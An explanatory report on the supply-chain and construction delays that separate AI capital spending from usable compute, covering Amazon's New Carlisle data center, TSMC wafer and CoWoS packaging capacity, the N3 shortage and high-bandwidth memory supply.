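# Physical bottlenecks and delays between AI investment and usable training compute

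## The stages between committed money and a running cluster

Companies train and run large AI models on clusters, which are halls of specialised chips, called accelerators, wired together so that thousands can share one calculation. Nvidia's GPUs dominate the market, but Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, the TPU and Trainium respectively. "Compute" means the amount of calculation these machines can do.

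Most of the money comes from hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centers. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Their spending on buildings, power equipment and servers is capital expenditure, or capex. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the five companies were on course to spend more on capex by the third quarter than their operations bring in.

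A company that has committed the money still needs finished chips and a building with enough electricity to run them, and both take months or years. How much these steps limit the rate at which money becomes AI capability depends on the step, because some only delay growth and others lower its rate.

### Two tracks to one cluster

Amazon's site near New Carlisle, Indiana, is a good project to follow because its history is unusually well documented. Amazon owns the chips there, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses them.

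Within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Amazon began its search for a site by asking electric utilities for locations, according to Weise and Metz's New York Times report, *At Amazon's biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI*. A subsidiary of American Electric Power (AEP) suggested farmland zoned for industry, and more than a dozen Amazon employees had visited it by the end of May 2023. Amazon owned the land by early 2024. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) uses satellite pictures and other records to date the start of land clearing to February 2024.

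The public heard of Amazon's plan in April 2024, and final approval came in August. Data Center Dynamics reported that construction had been going on for quite some time by the groundbreaking ceremony on September 30. A county commissioner said Amazon had started building on the promise of a development agreement. So the permit and building stages overlapped, at Amazon's risk.

Four general contractors then worked at once, with about 4,000 people on site in a typical week. A data center needs a substation to take power from the grid, backup generators for when the grid fails, and cooling. Amazon's chips are small enough to cool mostly with outside air. Denser designs need liquid cooling. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws over 100 kilowatts, around ten times as much as an ordinary data center rack, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The utility must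 also complete interconnection, which covers the studies, agreements and construction needed to connect a large user to the grid.

The chip track ran in parallel, mostly in other countries. It starts with a design, which takes years, and then an order. For Trainium2, the chip at New Carlisle, the main steps are these:

1. A factory prints the logic dies, the parts that calculate, on a silicon disc called a wafer. Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced wafers.
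2. SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data.
3. Advanced packaging joins logic and memory into one accelerator. TSMC's version has the name CoWoS.
4. Assemblers put the accelerators into servers and racks. Amazon puts 16 Trainium2 chips in a server and links four servers into a unit of 64 chips.

Epoch AI places logic fabrication about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and packaging about 8 weeks before, with the memory already in hand by the packaging stage. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-component data gives 10 weeks for logic, but counts from when the wafer is complete. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centers assumes one quarter from sale to working machine. Adding that quarter (13 weeks) to the 16 weeks gives a little under seven months from fabrication to use, not counting any wait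 for a place in the factory's schedule.

The parallel tracks of work come together at installation, when technicians bring racks into a finished hall, connect power, cooling and network cables, and test the system until software can spread a training run across it. Epoch AI counts the first seven buildings as operational from June 2025, and that October the head of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana.

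Amazon describes Project Rainier, the wider programme that includes the site, as fully operational less than one year after its announcement. This is true but slightly misleading as a measure of speed, because land clearing at New Carlisle came 16 months before the first buildings opened, and the site visits came about two years before.

### Delays that shift growth and limits that cap it

Lead time is the time from placing an order, or starting a project, to receiving something usable. A made-to-order sofa might take ten weeks to arrive, so a family moving house in June can order it in March and have it by their first evening. Ordering early doesn't shorten the lead time, but it means the family doesn't have to wait for the sofa after they move.

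A throughput limit is the most that a supplier or a whole industry can deliver in a given period, no matter how early customers order. For example, if a bakery's oven can produce only 300 loaves a day, a hotel that wants 400 fresh loaves on Saturday can't get them even by ordering a month ahead. The hotel can pay for priority on the 300, but that leaves other customers without bread and doesn't increase the total.

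A little algebra makes the difference plain. Let O(t) be the number of racks per year that a buyer orders at time t, and let L be the lead time. With no other constraint, deliveries are

D(t) = O(t − L).

If orders double every year, deliveries double every year too, L later. Now add a ceiling of K racks per year and ignore any backlog:

D(t) = min(O(t − L), K).

Suppose a buyer wants 100 racks this year, 200 next year and 400 the year after. If the only constraint is a nine-month lead time, the buyer can order nine months ahead and get every rack on time. If supply is capped at 250 racks a year, the buyer gets 100, 200 and 250, and ordering earlier doesn't help because it only offsets the lead time.

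In practice, ordering early means guessing demand and paying before anyone knows whether the guess was right. Suppliers can also raise throughput limits by building new production lines, though each new line has its own lead time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) says large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new memory lines. A throughput limit may therefore be fixed over one year, but over five years it may depend largely on whether someone ordered the factory in time.

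The critical path is the sequence of dependent steps that determines the finishing date. Speeding up a step outside that sequence does not make the project finish earlier. For example, chips that arrive in December for a data hall that opens in March produce no compute before March.

The site track seems to set the schedule at New Carlisle, at least for the later buildings. In February 2026, Epoch AI judged that buildings 12 to 16 were probably not yet running, because several generators looked incomplete. This evidence is limited because satellite pictures show roofs and generators but not racks, so a finished hall that was short of chips would look much like a working one.

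### Units of compute and power

Accelerators differ so much that chip counts are of little use, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, measured against the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI adds up the peak 8-bit operations per second of all the chips at a site and divides by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the figure for one H100. It put the first seven New Carlisle buildings at 300,000 H100-equivalents. They held nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, so each chip counts for roughly 0.6 of an H100. The unit measures only peak arithmetic speed, so two sites with equal ratings may train the same model at different speeds.

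People often confuse two common measures of a data center's power. IT power is the electricity available to servers, network switches and storage. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch multiplies IT power by 1.2 to get facility power for hyperscalers and by 1.4 for most other operators. In March 2026 it put New Carlisle's IT power at 910 megawatts, or about 1,090 megawatts of facility power, which many descriptions of the site round to 1.1 GW.

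Even IT power is well above what the accelerators use. For a typical site with Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.53 to account for the rest of the server, by 1.14 for other IT equipment and by 1.4 for the facility. Total site power is therefore 2.44 times chip power, so about 41% of the power entering the site reaches the accelerators.

The amount of compute per megawatt also varies between sites. Epoch AI's November 2026 directory lists OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 megawatts of IT power and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. New Carlisle has more power, at 1,037 megawatts, but less compute, at 818,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from early November, ranked New Carlisle first by IT power, but the later directory lists Colossus 2, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, at 1,246 megawatts.

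### The cost of New Carlisle

The site is still growing, so any figure for it needs a date. These are Epoch AI's estimates, and the last column is calculated from them. The final row is a projection.

| Date | Buildings running | IT power | H100-equivalents | Capital cost | Cost per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1–7 | 398 MW | 300,000 | $15.1 billion | $50,300 |
| December 2025 | 1–11 | 626 MW | 471,000 | $23.7 billion | $50,300 |
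| March 2026 | 1–16 | 910 MW | 686,000 | $34.5 billion | $50,300 |
| October 2026 | 1–18 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | $39.3 billion | $48,000 |
| March 2028 (projected) | 1–32 | 1,925 MW | 1,746,000 | $72.9 billion | $41,800 |

The widely cited rounded figures of $35 billion and 700,000 H100-equivalents come from the March 2026 row. In the October figures, a gigawatt of IT power cost about $38 billion and a gigawatt of facility power about $32 billion.

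Epoch AI estimates each site's cost by multiplying its power by the same $38 billion rate, whatever the chip, so the rate is not evidence of what New Carlisle in particular costs. Amazon designs its own chips and may well pay less per watt than an Nvidia customer, or it may pay more. The power figures are also uncertain. Epoch expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The October 2026 opening of buildings 17 and 18 is inferred from the date of their roofs, plus an allowance for unfinished cooling and testing.

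In Epoch's model, $26 billion of every $38 billion pays for servers and networking, and $12 billion pays for construction. For the site as of October 2026, that is about $26.9 billion and $12.4 billion, or roughly $33,000 and $15,000 per H100-equivalent. Construction includes the building, its mechanical and electrical equipment, land, and utility works such as substations. The rate has no separate price for power equipment. A site with its own power plant would cost more. For example, a West Virginia campus of the cloud company Nscale is projected to cost $71 billion including its plant, with $47 billion of that for chips, according to The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal*. Chips are about 66% of the cost of that campus, compared with 68% for servers and networking in Epoch's model.

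Buyers have a reason to finish the hall before the servers arrive. An empty one-gigawatt hall ties up $12 billion, while the servers to fill it tie up $26 billion and grow obsolete while they sit in a warehouse.

The cost per H100-equivalent falls in the last two rows because Epoch's figures imply about 1,040 H100-equivalents per megawatt for the newer buildings, up from about 750 for the first sixteen. Epoch assumes that buildings 19 to 32 use Trainium3, the next generation of chip, and its figures for buildings 17 and 18 give nearly the same ratio. With cost per watt held constant, better chips make compute cheaper even if construction is no faster.

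### From announcement to use

News reports often group very different sums together as "AI investment". The least firm is an announced sum, which states an intention and can prove too high or too low. Amazon promised $11 billion for 16 buildings at New Carlisle and by mid-2025 was planning almost twice as many buildings. Epoch's construction rate gives $10.9 billion for the original 16, so the promise may never have included the chips. The Energy Mag reports that Microsoft signed a letter of intent for the West Virginia campus in March 2026 and dropped it that summer, and that Anthropic took its place.

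Contracts bind the parties but often include exit options. Anthropic's deal there runs for six years, and the first chips are due only in late 2027. According to Utility Dive, the power contract for another group of Amazon data centers in Indiana includes a one-time option, open until March 2029, to cut capacity by 1,200 megawatts. Investment deals can also be conditional. Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and said it could invest up to $20 billion more in the future.

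Booked capex is firmer because it records spending on actual assets, but it includes land and unfinished data halls that provide no computing capacity. Epoch's cost estimates instead assign a building's full capital cost to the date it opens, even if the owner repays the loans years later.

Delivered chips are even closer to usable compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the world total at roughly 15 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. Some were presumably still waiting to be installed, given the one-quarter lag that Epoch assumes.

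Less compute is in use than is installed. Epoch AI estimates that idle time and maintenance keep average power consumption at 60 to 80% of capacity, and finds that much of the world's AI compute is held outside the leading laboratories. Even at New Carlisle, training new models is only one use of the machines. An Anthropic co-founder told Weise and Metz that the company could use the whole site for one big training run, but an Amazon vice president said that a complex of this size would be inefficient if it were used only for training, and that he expected the same machines to serve customers as well.

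## Logic wafers and advanced packaging

An accelerator takes roughly four months to make once a factory has capacity for it, but getting that capacity is a bigger obstacle than the production time. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. By 2026, there was a good case that logic wafers had become scarcer than packaging capacity.

### From wafer to accelerator

TSMC builds logic dies in layers on wafers 300 millimetres across. A lithography machine prints each layer's pattern one patch per exposure, and the maximum patch size, called the reticle limit, is about 26 by 33 millimetres. The dies in leading accelerators are close to this limit, so a designer who wants more silicon in one accelerator has to join several dies. TSMC's recent manufacturing generations, or nodes, are N5, N3 and N2, its 5-, 3- and 2-nanometre families.

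Some dies on every wafer fail. Epoch AI puts the usual yield at advanced nodes between 50% and 85%, with large dies doing worse because each has more area in which a defect can fall. It works out how many wafers a batch of accelerators needs like this:

wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators per wafer if every die worked × die yield × packaging yield)

Take a wafer with room for 60 large dies and an accelerator that needs two of them. With a die yield of 70%, the wafer gives 42 good dies, enough for 21 accelerators. If 97% survive packaging, about 20 come out, and a million accelerators need about 49,000 wafers. (The inputs are illustrative, though the yields sit inside Epoch's ranges.)

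CoWoS stands for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. TSMC places the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very dense wiring. At this stage, many interposers are still joined in a wafer of their own. TSMC then cuts them apart and bonds each one to a substrate, a small board with coarser wiring that carries power and signals between the chips and the rest of the server. The interposer is needed because an ordinary circuit board has no room for the thousands of fine, short wires that a processor needs to read its memory at full speed.

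A packaging failure is expensive because it also ruins the good dies and memory already attached. Epoch AI assumes yields of 95 to 99% for CoWoS-S, the mature version. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use CoWoS-L, a newer version for designs with several dies, and its yields started lower. A change to one of the chip masks fixed the worst of the yield problem by late 2024.

The 16-week and 8-week lags from the previous section are midpoints of fairly wide ranges. In its fuller methodology, Epoch AI estimates that the logic wafer is finished 8 to 14 weeks before the accelerator ships. Testing and cutting the wafer takes one to four weeks, and packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight more.

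### Larger packages and the wafer's edge

Package size matters because fewer large interposers fit on each round wafer. According to *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026), TSMC already mass-produces CoWoS packages 5.5 times the reticle limit with a yield of at least 98%, and plans a version 14 times the limit for 2028, with space for up to 20 memory stacks.

Larger interposers use less of a wafer's area. A square interposer of 5.5 reticles measures about 69 millimetres on each side, and nine fit on a wafer in a three-by-three block. At 14 reticles, the side is about 110 millimetres. A two-by-two block of these would measure 310 millimetres corner to corner, which is wider than the wafer, so at most three fit. Each large package holds about 2.5 times as much silicon as the smaller one, but a wafer yields only a third as many, so the total silicon per wafer falls by about 15%. Real interposers aren't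 exactly square, so the true counts will differ a little.

TSMC plans to replace the round wafer with a rectangular panel, a technique it calls CoPoS. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) gives a target of mid-2027 for pilot production and a projection of 2028 to 2029 for mass production. Until then, the number of accelerators will grow more slowly than the number of packaging wafers, though each accelerator will also be more powerful.

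### Packaging capacity since 2023

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI relies on year-end estimates from the trade outlets SemiWiki, TrendForce and DigiTimes. In June 2026 TrendForce passed on a higher forecast for 2026 that the Taiwanese newspaper Economic Daily News had obtained from institutional investors. The growth factors below are calculated from the midpoints.

| Date | Estimated wafers per month | Growth on the year before | Source |
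|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – | Epoch AI, from SemiWiki |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6× | Epoch AI, from SemiWiki |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9× | Epoch AI, from SemiWiki and TrendForce |
| End of 2026 (forecast) | 90,000–110,000 | 1.4× | Epoch AI, from SemiWiki and DigiTimes |
| 2026 (later forecast) | 120,000–140,000 | 1.9× | TrendForce, from Economic Daily News |

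The two forecasts for 2026 don't overlap. Growth in packaging has slowed sharply if the lower one is right, but hardly at all if the higher one is. The higher forecast is the latest available, but it is a third-hand report of what capacity "could reach". TSMC itself has given only a growth rate. In May 2026 it forecast that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, which compounds to about 19-fold.

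Year-end rates also overstate how many wafers could be packaged during a year of growth. TSMC reached 70,000 wafers a month, equivalent to 840,000 a year, only in December 2025. If its capacity rose steadily from 37,500 a month over the year, it could have packaged about 645,000 wafers in 2025.

### Who used the supply in 2025

Epoch AI tried to measure which component limited accelerator production in 2025. It started with its own estimates of how many chips Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon sold each quarter, and used manufacturing lags to work out when those chips had passed through each stage of production. It then added chips that had been made but not yet sold, including 600,000 to 700,000 Nvidia H20s left unsold because of US export controls. It used die sizes, memory capacities and yields to convert the chip counts into quantities of wafers, packaging and memory.

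Epoch estimated the total supply of logic by dividing TSMC's revenue from each node by an estimated wafer price, about $20,000 for N3 and $17,500 for N5, and scaling the result up to include other manufacturers. Nobody outside the companies knows the real prices, yields or lags, so Epoch ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each unknown from a plausible range and calculates the shares. The published figure is the median of the results, with an interval that contains 90% of them.

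Epoch AI found that the four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90% of its high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. The fuller version gives slightly lower figures of 87%, 90% and 10%, respectively. Epoch concluded that packaging and memory had probably been the bottleneck, since AI companies were already using nearly all of both, while phones and other products still used most of the logic.

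The four designers used 98% of CoWoS supply in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. From the second quarter of 2025 they used 83 to 86%, as TSMC's new lines opened. The packaging shortage had eased somewhat well before reports of a wafer shortage appeared.

These estimates derive chip counts from revenue and assumed prices, which works badly in quarters when a company sells two generations at once. Epoch also couldn't model the stocks of parts held for Google's and Amazon's chips, so it probably understates what those two companies used. Outside estimates mostly agree with Epoch's. For Nvidia's packaging in 2024, Epoch estimates 187,000 wafers and JP Morgan 192,000. The gap is wider for Google in 2025, where Epoch estimates 81,000 and JP Morgan 96,000, but JP Morgan's figure may include chips for other companies.

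The share estimates are more reliable than the conclusions about bottlenecks drawn from them, because a buyer with a tenth of the supply can still be short if other customers have booked the rest. According to VectorShift's summary of TSMC's October 2025 earnings call, management described both wafer and packaging capacity for AI as very tight.

Epoch's logic figure also combines two nodes. Its quarterly estimates add up to about 3.8 million advanced wafers worldwide in 2025, of which only 1.4 million were N3. Most accelerators that year used N5-family processes. A tenth of the total is about 380,000 wafers. If all of those had been made on N3, they would have used 27% of N3 output, before any growth in demand. Accelerators made roughly this shift to N3 in 2026.

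### The N3 shortage of 2026

In March, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) argued in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that N3 wafers had replaced packaging as the main constraint. They work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that models the chip industry factory by factory. Nvidia is moving from Blackwell, an N5-family chip, to Rubin, which uses N3. Google switched to N3 with its seventh-generation TPU, Amazon is switching with Trainium3, and AMD had already switched. Nvidia's new server processor and much of the networking equipment around the accelerators also use N3.

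Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI chips of all these kinds will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They expect TSMC to run its N3 lines above 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by having other fabs process some layers. TSMC can't install more machines because it has run out of cleanroom space. They don't expect TSMC to catch up with demand for two years.

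The remaining option is to reallocate wafers from other customers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that smartphone chips will use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. Moving 5% of these to accelerators would free about 21,850 wafers, which they estimate would make about 100,000 more Rubin GPUs or 300,000 more seventh-generation TPUs. Moving 25% would free about 109,000 wafers, enough for 700,000 Rubins or 1.5 million TPUs by their estimate.

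The larger case gives about 6 Rubins per wafer, or 14 TPUs. This is oddly low compared with the roughly 20 two-die accelerators in the earlier example. Part of the gap may come from the N3 processors and networking chips in a Rubin system, which also need wafers, but Chiam and colleagues do not show how they calculated their results. If their yields are too pessimistic, the gain from each phone wafer could be two or three times larger. The extra accelerators would still need memory and packaging.

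The example is plausible because rising memory prices are making phones more expensive. In March, Chiam and colleagues saw signs that phone makers would cut their plans from slight growth to a decline of more than 10%. Many phone chips are also due to move to N2, which would free N3 capacity without leaving anyone worse off.

### TSMC's account

The firm's own statements support most of this, though not the ranking. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, gives a Chinese transcript of the earnings call of October 15, 2026. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said there that the company doesn't normally add capacity to a node once it has reached its target. For N3 it is making an exception, with these dates for volume production, all of them still plans:

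- a new fab in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2027
- the second Arizona fab in the third quarter of 2027
- the second fab in Japan in 2028
- another Tainan fab, new in the October announcement, in the first half of 2028

None of these will add wafer supply in 2026. In the meantime, TSMC is converting N5 tools to N3 and getting more output from existing lines. Conversion is much quicker than construction, but it reduces capacity for the N5-family wafers that Blackwell still needs, and Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin in 2026.

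These measures have had some effect. N3 accounted for 28% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the last quarter of 2025 and 33% in the third quarter of 2026, while total revenue rose from about $33.7 billion to $46.7 billion. If wafers made up a steady share of total revenue, N3 sales rose by about 60% in nine months. Higher prices may explain some of that increase, so wafer output probably rose by less. Still, N3 supply grew quickly throughout the shortage, though more slowly than demand.

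Wei sounded less relaxed about packaging than SemiAnalysis, whose heading for the subject was "Tight but Easing". According to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026), he said that TSMC struggles to fully meet CoWoS demand even though it greatly expands capacity every year. The investors behind TrendForce's June report expected the shortfall to shrink from about 20% to 10% by the end of 2026. Wafers and packaging were therefore both in short supply. The better reason to think wafers matter more is that TSMC, as Chiam and colleagues point out, plans its packaging lines around the wafers it expects to have, since any extra lines would have no dies to package.

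### Why a fab takes years

Building a fab takes a long time because its main steps must happen in order. Builders put up the shell, then fit out the cleanroom, which provides the filtered air, steady temperature and vibration control that the chipmaking tools need. TSMC can move the tools in only after the cleanroom is ready. Engineers then connect and calibrate them and run test wafers until enough dies work. Output rises over several more quarters.

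By TSMC's October dates, the extra Tainan fab should start production 15 to 20 months after its announcement. TSMC already makes N3 chips in Tainan, so it has trained staff, nearby suppliers and a working process there. A reasonable estimate for an expansion of this kind is about two years, including the time to reach full output.

A fab in a new region takes longer. TSMC announced its second Arizona fab in December 2022. The building is finished, but installing and tuning the tools will take most of another year, bringing the total wait to more than four and a half years. Some of that wait was TSMC's choice, since a company in no hurry can leave a finished building empty. TSMC is also considering Texas, but so far has only sent a team to look.

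A limited supply of chipmaking tools may lengthen these times. On TSMC's July earnings call (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), finance chief Wendell Huang said the company foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion. By October he was describing equipment supply as tight, although he said TSMC had prepared for it with its suppliers. A new node takes longest. Wei said on the July call that there are "no shortcuts" and that developing a node, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years.

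### Why TSMC invested late

The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. Chiam and colleagues say the company was "caught flat-footed". New capacity takes two years to come online, so the spending TSMC began in 2025 mostly adds wafer output in 2027.

TSMC's caution was easier to defend at the time. By Epoch's figures, the four big accelerator designers used about 7% of its advanced logic in 2024. Doubling its fab network for customers with such a small share would have been a large risk, because a half-empty fab costs nearly as much to own as a full one. TSMC's profits depend on keeping its production lines full. In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), management gave higher utilisation as one reason gross margin rose to 62.3%.

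The company now has much stronger evidence of demand. It has sent staff to check on construction and power at American data centers, and Wei reported in October that the feedback was good. It raised its 2026 capex budget from at most $56 billion in January to $60–64 billion in July, an increase Morningstar attributes to hyperscalers raising their budgets for 2027. Its 2025 capex was about $41 billion, judging by the percentage increase Longport reported in January.

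Chipmakers need time to spend a bigger budget, and more time to turn that spending into capacity. TSMC spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. To reach $60 billion, the bottom of its range for the year, it must spend $19.4 billion in the last quarter, 40% more than in the third. It may well do so, because payments for large tools are uneven.

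Wafer production on advanced processes gets 70 to 80% of the 2026 budget, while packaging, testing, mask making and some other items share 10 to 20%, or between $6 billion and $13 billion. But packaging capacity roughly doubled in 2025, which suggests that the same spending relieves a packaging shortage much faster than a wafer shortage.

### What other manufacturers can add

Samsung and Intel are TSMC's only rivals in advanced logic. If TSMC has 90% of the capacity, the remaining 10% comes to about 380,000 wafers a year at 2025 levels, about as many as the four accelerator designers used in total that year. Other products already fill much of this capacity, though, and TSMC's process is ahead of both rivals'. A designer also can't send Samsung a chip design made for TSMC's process, because each company's process has its own rules. Engineers would have to redo much of the physical layout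 and test it again.

The firmest case so far is Tesla, which is having its AI5 and AI6 chips made at both Samsung and TSMC. Chiam and colleagues also report that Samsung has entered Nvidia's data center supply chain. Intel has political backing in Washington, but they name no large accelerator with logic dies made by Intel. These developments may matter for chips that reach customers in 2028, but they do little for those arriving in 2026 and 2027.

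Packaging is easier to move to another company than wafer production because the dies are already finished. TSMC has passed CoWoS work to the specialist packagers ASE and Amkor, and Nvidia used Amkor for H200 chips meant for China. Intel's alternative, EMIB, joins dies through small silicon bridges in the substrate, so it needs no full-size interposer. Amazon is adopting it to some extent for Trainium, as is Google for its TPU. Wei replied in October that CoWoS remains customers' first choice, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

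According to the forecast TrendForce relayed, the outside packagers could add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, bringing the industry total close to 200,000. That would add over 40% to TSMC's own capacity. N3 wafers have no comparable outside source. TSMC is discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, a chip plant that Elon Musk's companies plan to build, but Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any such fab itself.

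## High-bandwidth memory

TSMC can't start packaging an accelerator until its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) arrives, so a shortage of HBM leaves finished logic dies unused. Memory makers could produce far more HBM in the factories they already have, but only by making less memory for phones, PCs and ordinary servers. HBM output therefore depends on prices as well as factory space, and in early 2026 prices gave makers less reason to switch to HBM.

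### Why accelerators need stacked memory

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learned in training, and a processor has to read them from memory repeatedly. If the memory is slow, the processor sits idle. Most computers use memory chips called DRAM, and the current standard for PCs and servers is DDR5. A DDR5 module has 64 data connections and moves roughly 50 gigabytes a second.

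HBM is also DRAM, but a stack of HBM4, the newest generation in volume production, has 2,048 data connections. At 11 gigabits a second per connection, one stack moves about 2.8 terabytes a second. Eight stacks could deliver 200 gigabytes of weights in 9 milliseconds, while eight DDR5 modules would need about half a second.

To build a stack, a memory maker etches tiny vertical holes through DRAM dies and fills them with metal so signals can pass between layers. It grinds the dies thin and bonds 8 or 12 of them on top of a base die, which handles traffic between the stack and the processor. SK Hynix, the largest HBM supplier, now needs some of TSMC's wafers for its base dies. It made its own up to HBM3E, the previous generation, but uses a TSMC logic process for HBM4, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*.

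One bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer works with probability y, a stack of n layers works with probability yⁿ. At an illustrative 99% per layer, about 92% of 8-layer stacks work, compared with about 89% of 12-layer stacks.

A stack can also work but be too slow to sell. Nvidia wanted about 11 gigabits a second per connection for HBM4, and in March 2026 Chiam and colleagues wrote that makers were struggling to reach this speed at acceptable yields. They thought Micron was behind its two rivals, although Micron had told investors the previous December that its HBM4 exceeded 11 gigabits a second and would ramp up with high yields. The problem seems to have eased since, at least at SK Hynix, which said in October that HBM4 yields had beaten its plan. 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*, report that the company raised its target as a result.

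### HBM and ordinary memory share the same wafers

Chiam and colleagues estimate that a gigabit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabit of ordinary DRAM, rising to nearly four times with HBM4 and further with its successor, HBM4E. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) give the same three-to-one ratio against DDR5. HBM takes more capacity because its dies need extra area for the vertical connections and the wide interface, and because stacking ruins some good dies.

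Suppose a company makes 100,000 wafers a month and uses 20,000 for HBM. Each wafer can hold either 12 units of ordinary memory or a smaller amount of HBM, which is 4 units at the three-to-one ratio and 3 units at four to one.

| Case | HBM wafers | HBM output | Ordinary wafers | Ordinary output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, at 3 to 1 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 960,000 |
| Double the HBM, at 3 to 1 | 40,000 | 160,000 | 60,000 | 720,000 |
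| Double the HBM, at 4 to 1 | 53,300 | 160,000 | 46,700 | 560,000 |

Doubling HBM output reduces ordinary memory output by a quarter in the second row and by over 40% in the third. The starting split is close to the real one. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of the gigabits customers want in 2026, which would take about 22% of the wafers if each gigabit of HBM uses three times as much wafer area as a gigabit of ordinary memory.

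They also estimate that a 25% fall in sales of consumer devices would free ordinary memory equal, in gigabits, to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. The same wafers would hold only a third or a quarter as much HBM, so the added HBM would cover 20 to 27% of that demand. Their base case is a fall in sales of 10 to 15%, and they think memory makers have already planned for it.

AI servers need ordinary memory besides HBM. The processor that accompanies Nvidia's Rubin chips carries 1,536 gigabytes of it, three times as much as its predecessor. If memory makers convert too many wafers to HBM, they risk leaving the same servers short of ordinary memory.

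### The shortage in the makers' own accounts

By December 2025, Micron had agreed prices and volumes for all the HBM it would make in 2026. It expected limited supply to hold growth in the industry's DRAM shipments to around 20%, and said it couldn't meet demand in any part of its market.

Ten months later the makers had sold much further ahead. SK Hynix said its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars* (2026). That claim includes volumes still under negotiation. SK Hynix (2026) says its signed long-term contracts with 14 customers cover just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Samsung had sold all its 2027 HBM and was still receiving requests for more, as 권 (2026) reports in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. Micron had committed more than 75% of its 2027 output,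 according to Asianet Newsable's *Micron CEO Says 'We Cannot Fulfill The Demand'*.

Memory makers are earning very high profits. SK Hynix's operating margin was 80% in the third quarter, up from 47% a year earlier. Samsung's chip division earned 106.5 trillion won, about $80 billion, in the same quarter. But *Samsung sees AI memory demand outstripping supply, raising cost concerns* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the company's mobile and networks businesses lost 0.6 trillion won because of cost pressures. Samsung's phone business is exposed to high memory prices even though the company makes its own memory.

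SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, and Samsung expects the shortage to continue through 2028. Micron said in June that supply should improve gradually in 2028, but that it couldn't predict when supply would meet demand.

All three forecasts come from sellers who benefit when customers fear a long shortage. Investors also reward forecasts of a longer shortage. Samsung's shares fell by as much as 6.2% on the day of its results, partly because its outlook was less bullish than SK Hynix's, according to Financial Express' *Samsung's AI chip boom* (2026).

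The makers' construction plans are a better guide to supply, though any of these dates may slip.

| Company | Site | Planned date |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | M15X, Cheongju | Full capacity by the end of 2026 |
| SK Hynix | Yongin, phase 1 | Full-scale operation in 2027 |
| Micron | First Idaho fab; Tongluo, Taiwan | Mid-2027 |
| Micron | Japan; second Idaho fab | Mid-2028 |
| Micron | First New York fab | 2030 or later |

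The mid-2027 and mid-2028 dates come from MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Sees Tighter Memory Supply Through 2028, Plans Buyback Restart*, which covers a company event in the last quarter of 2026. In December 2025, Micron expected the second Idaho fab to be operational by the end of 2028, so the fab may now be due about six months earlier.

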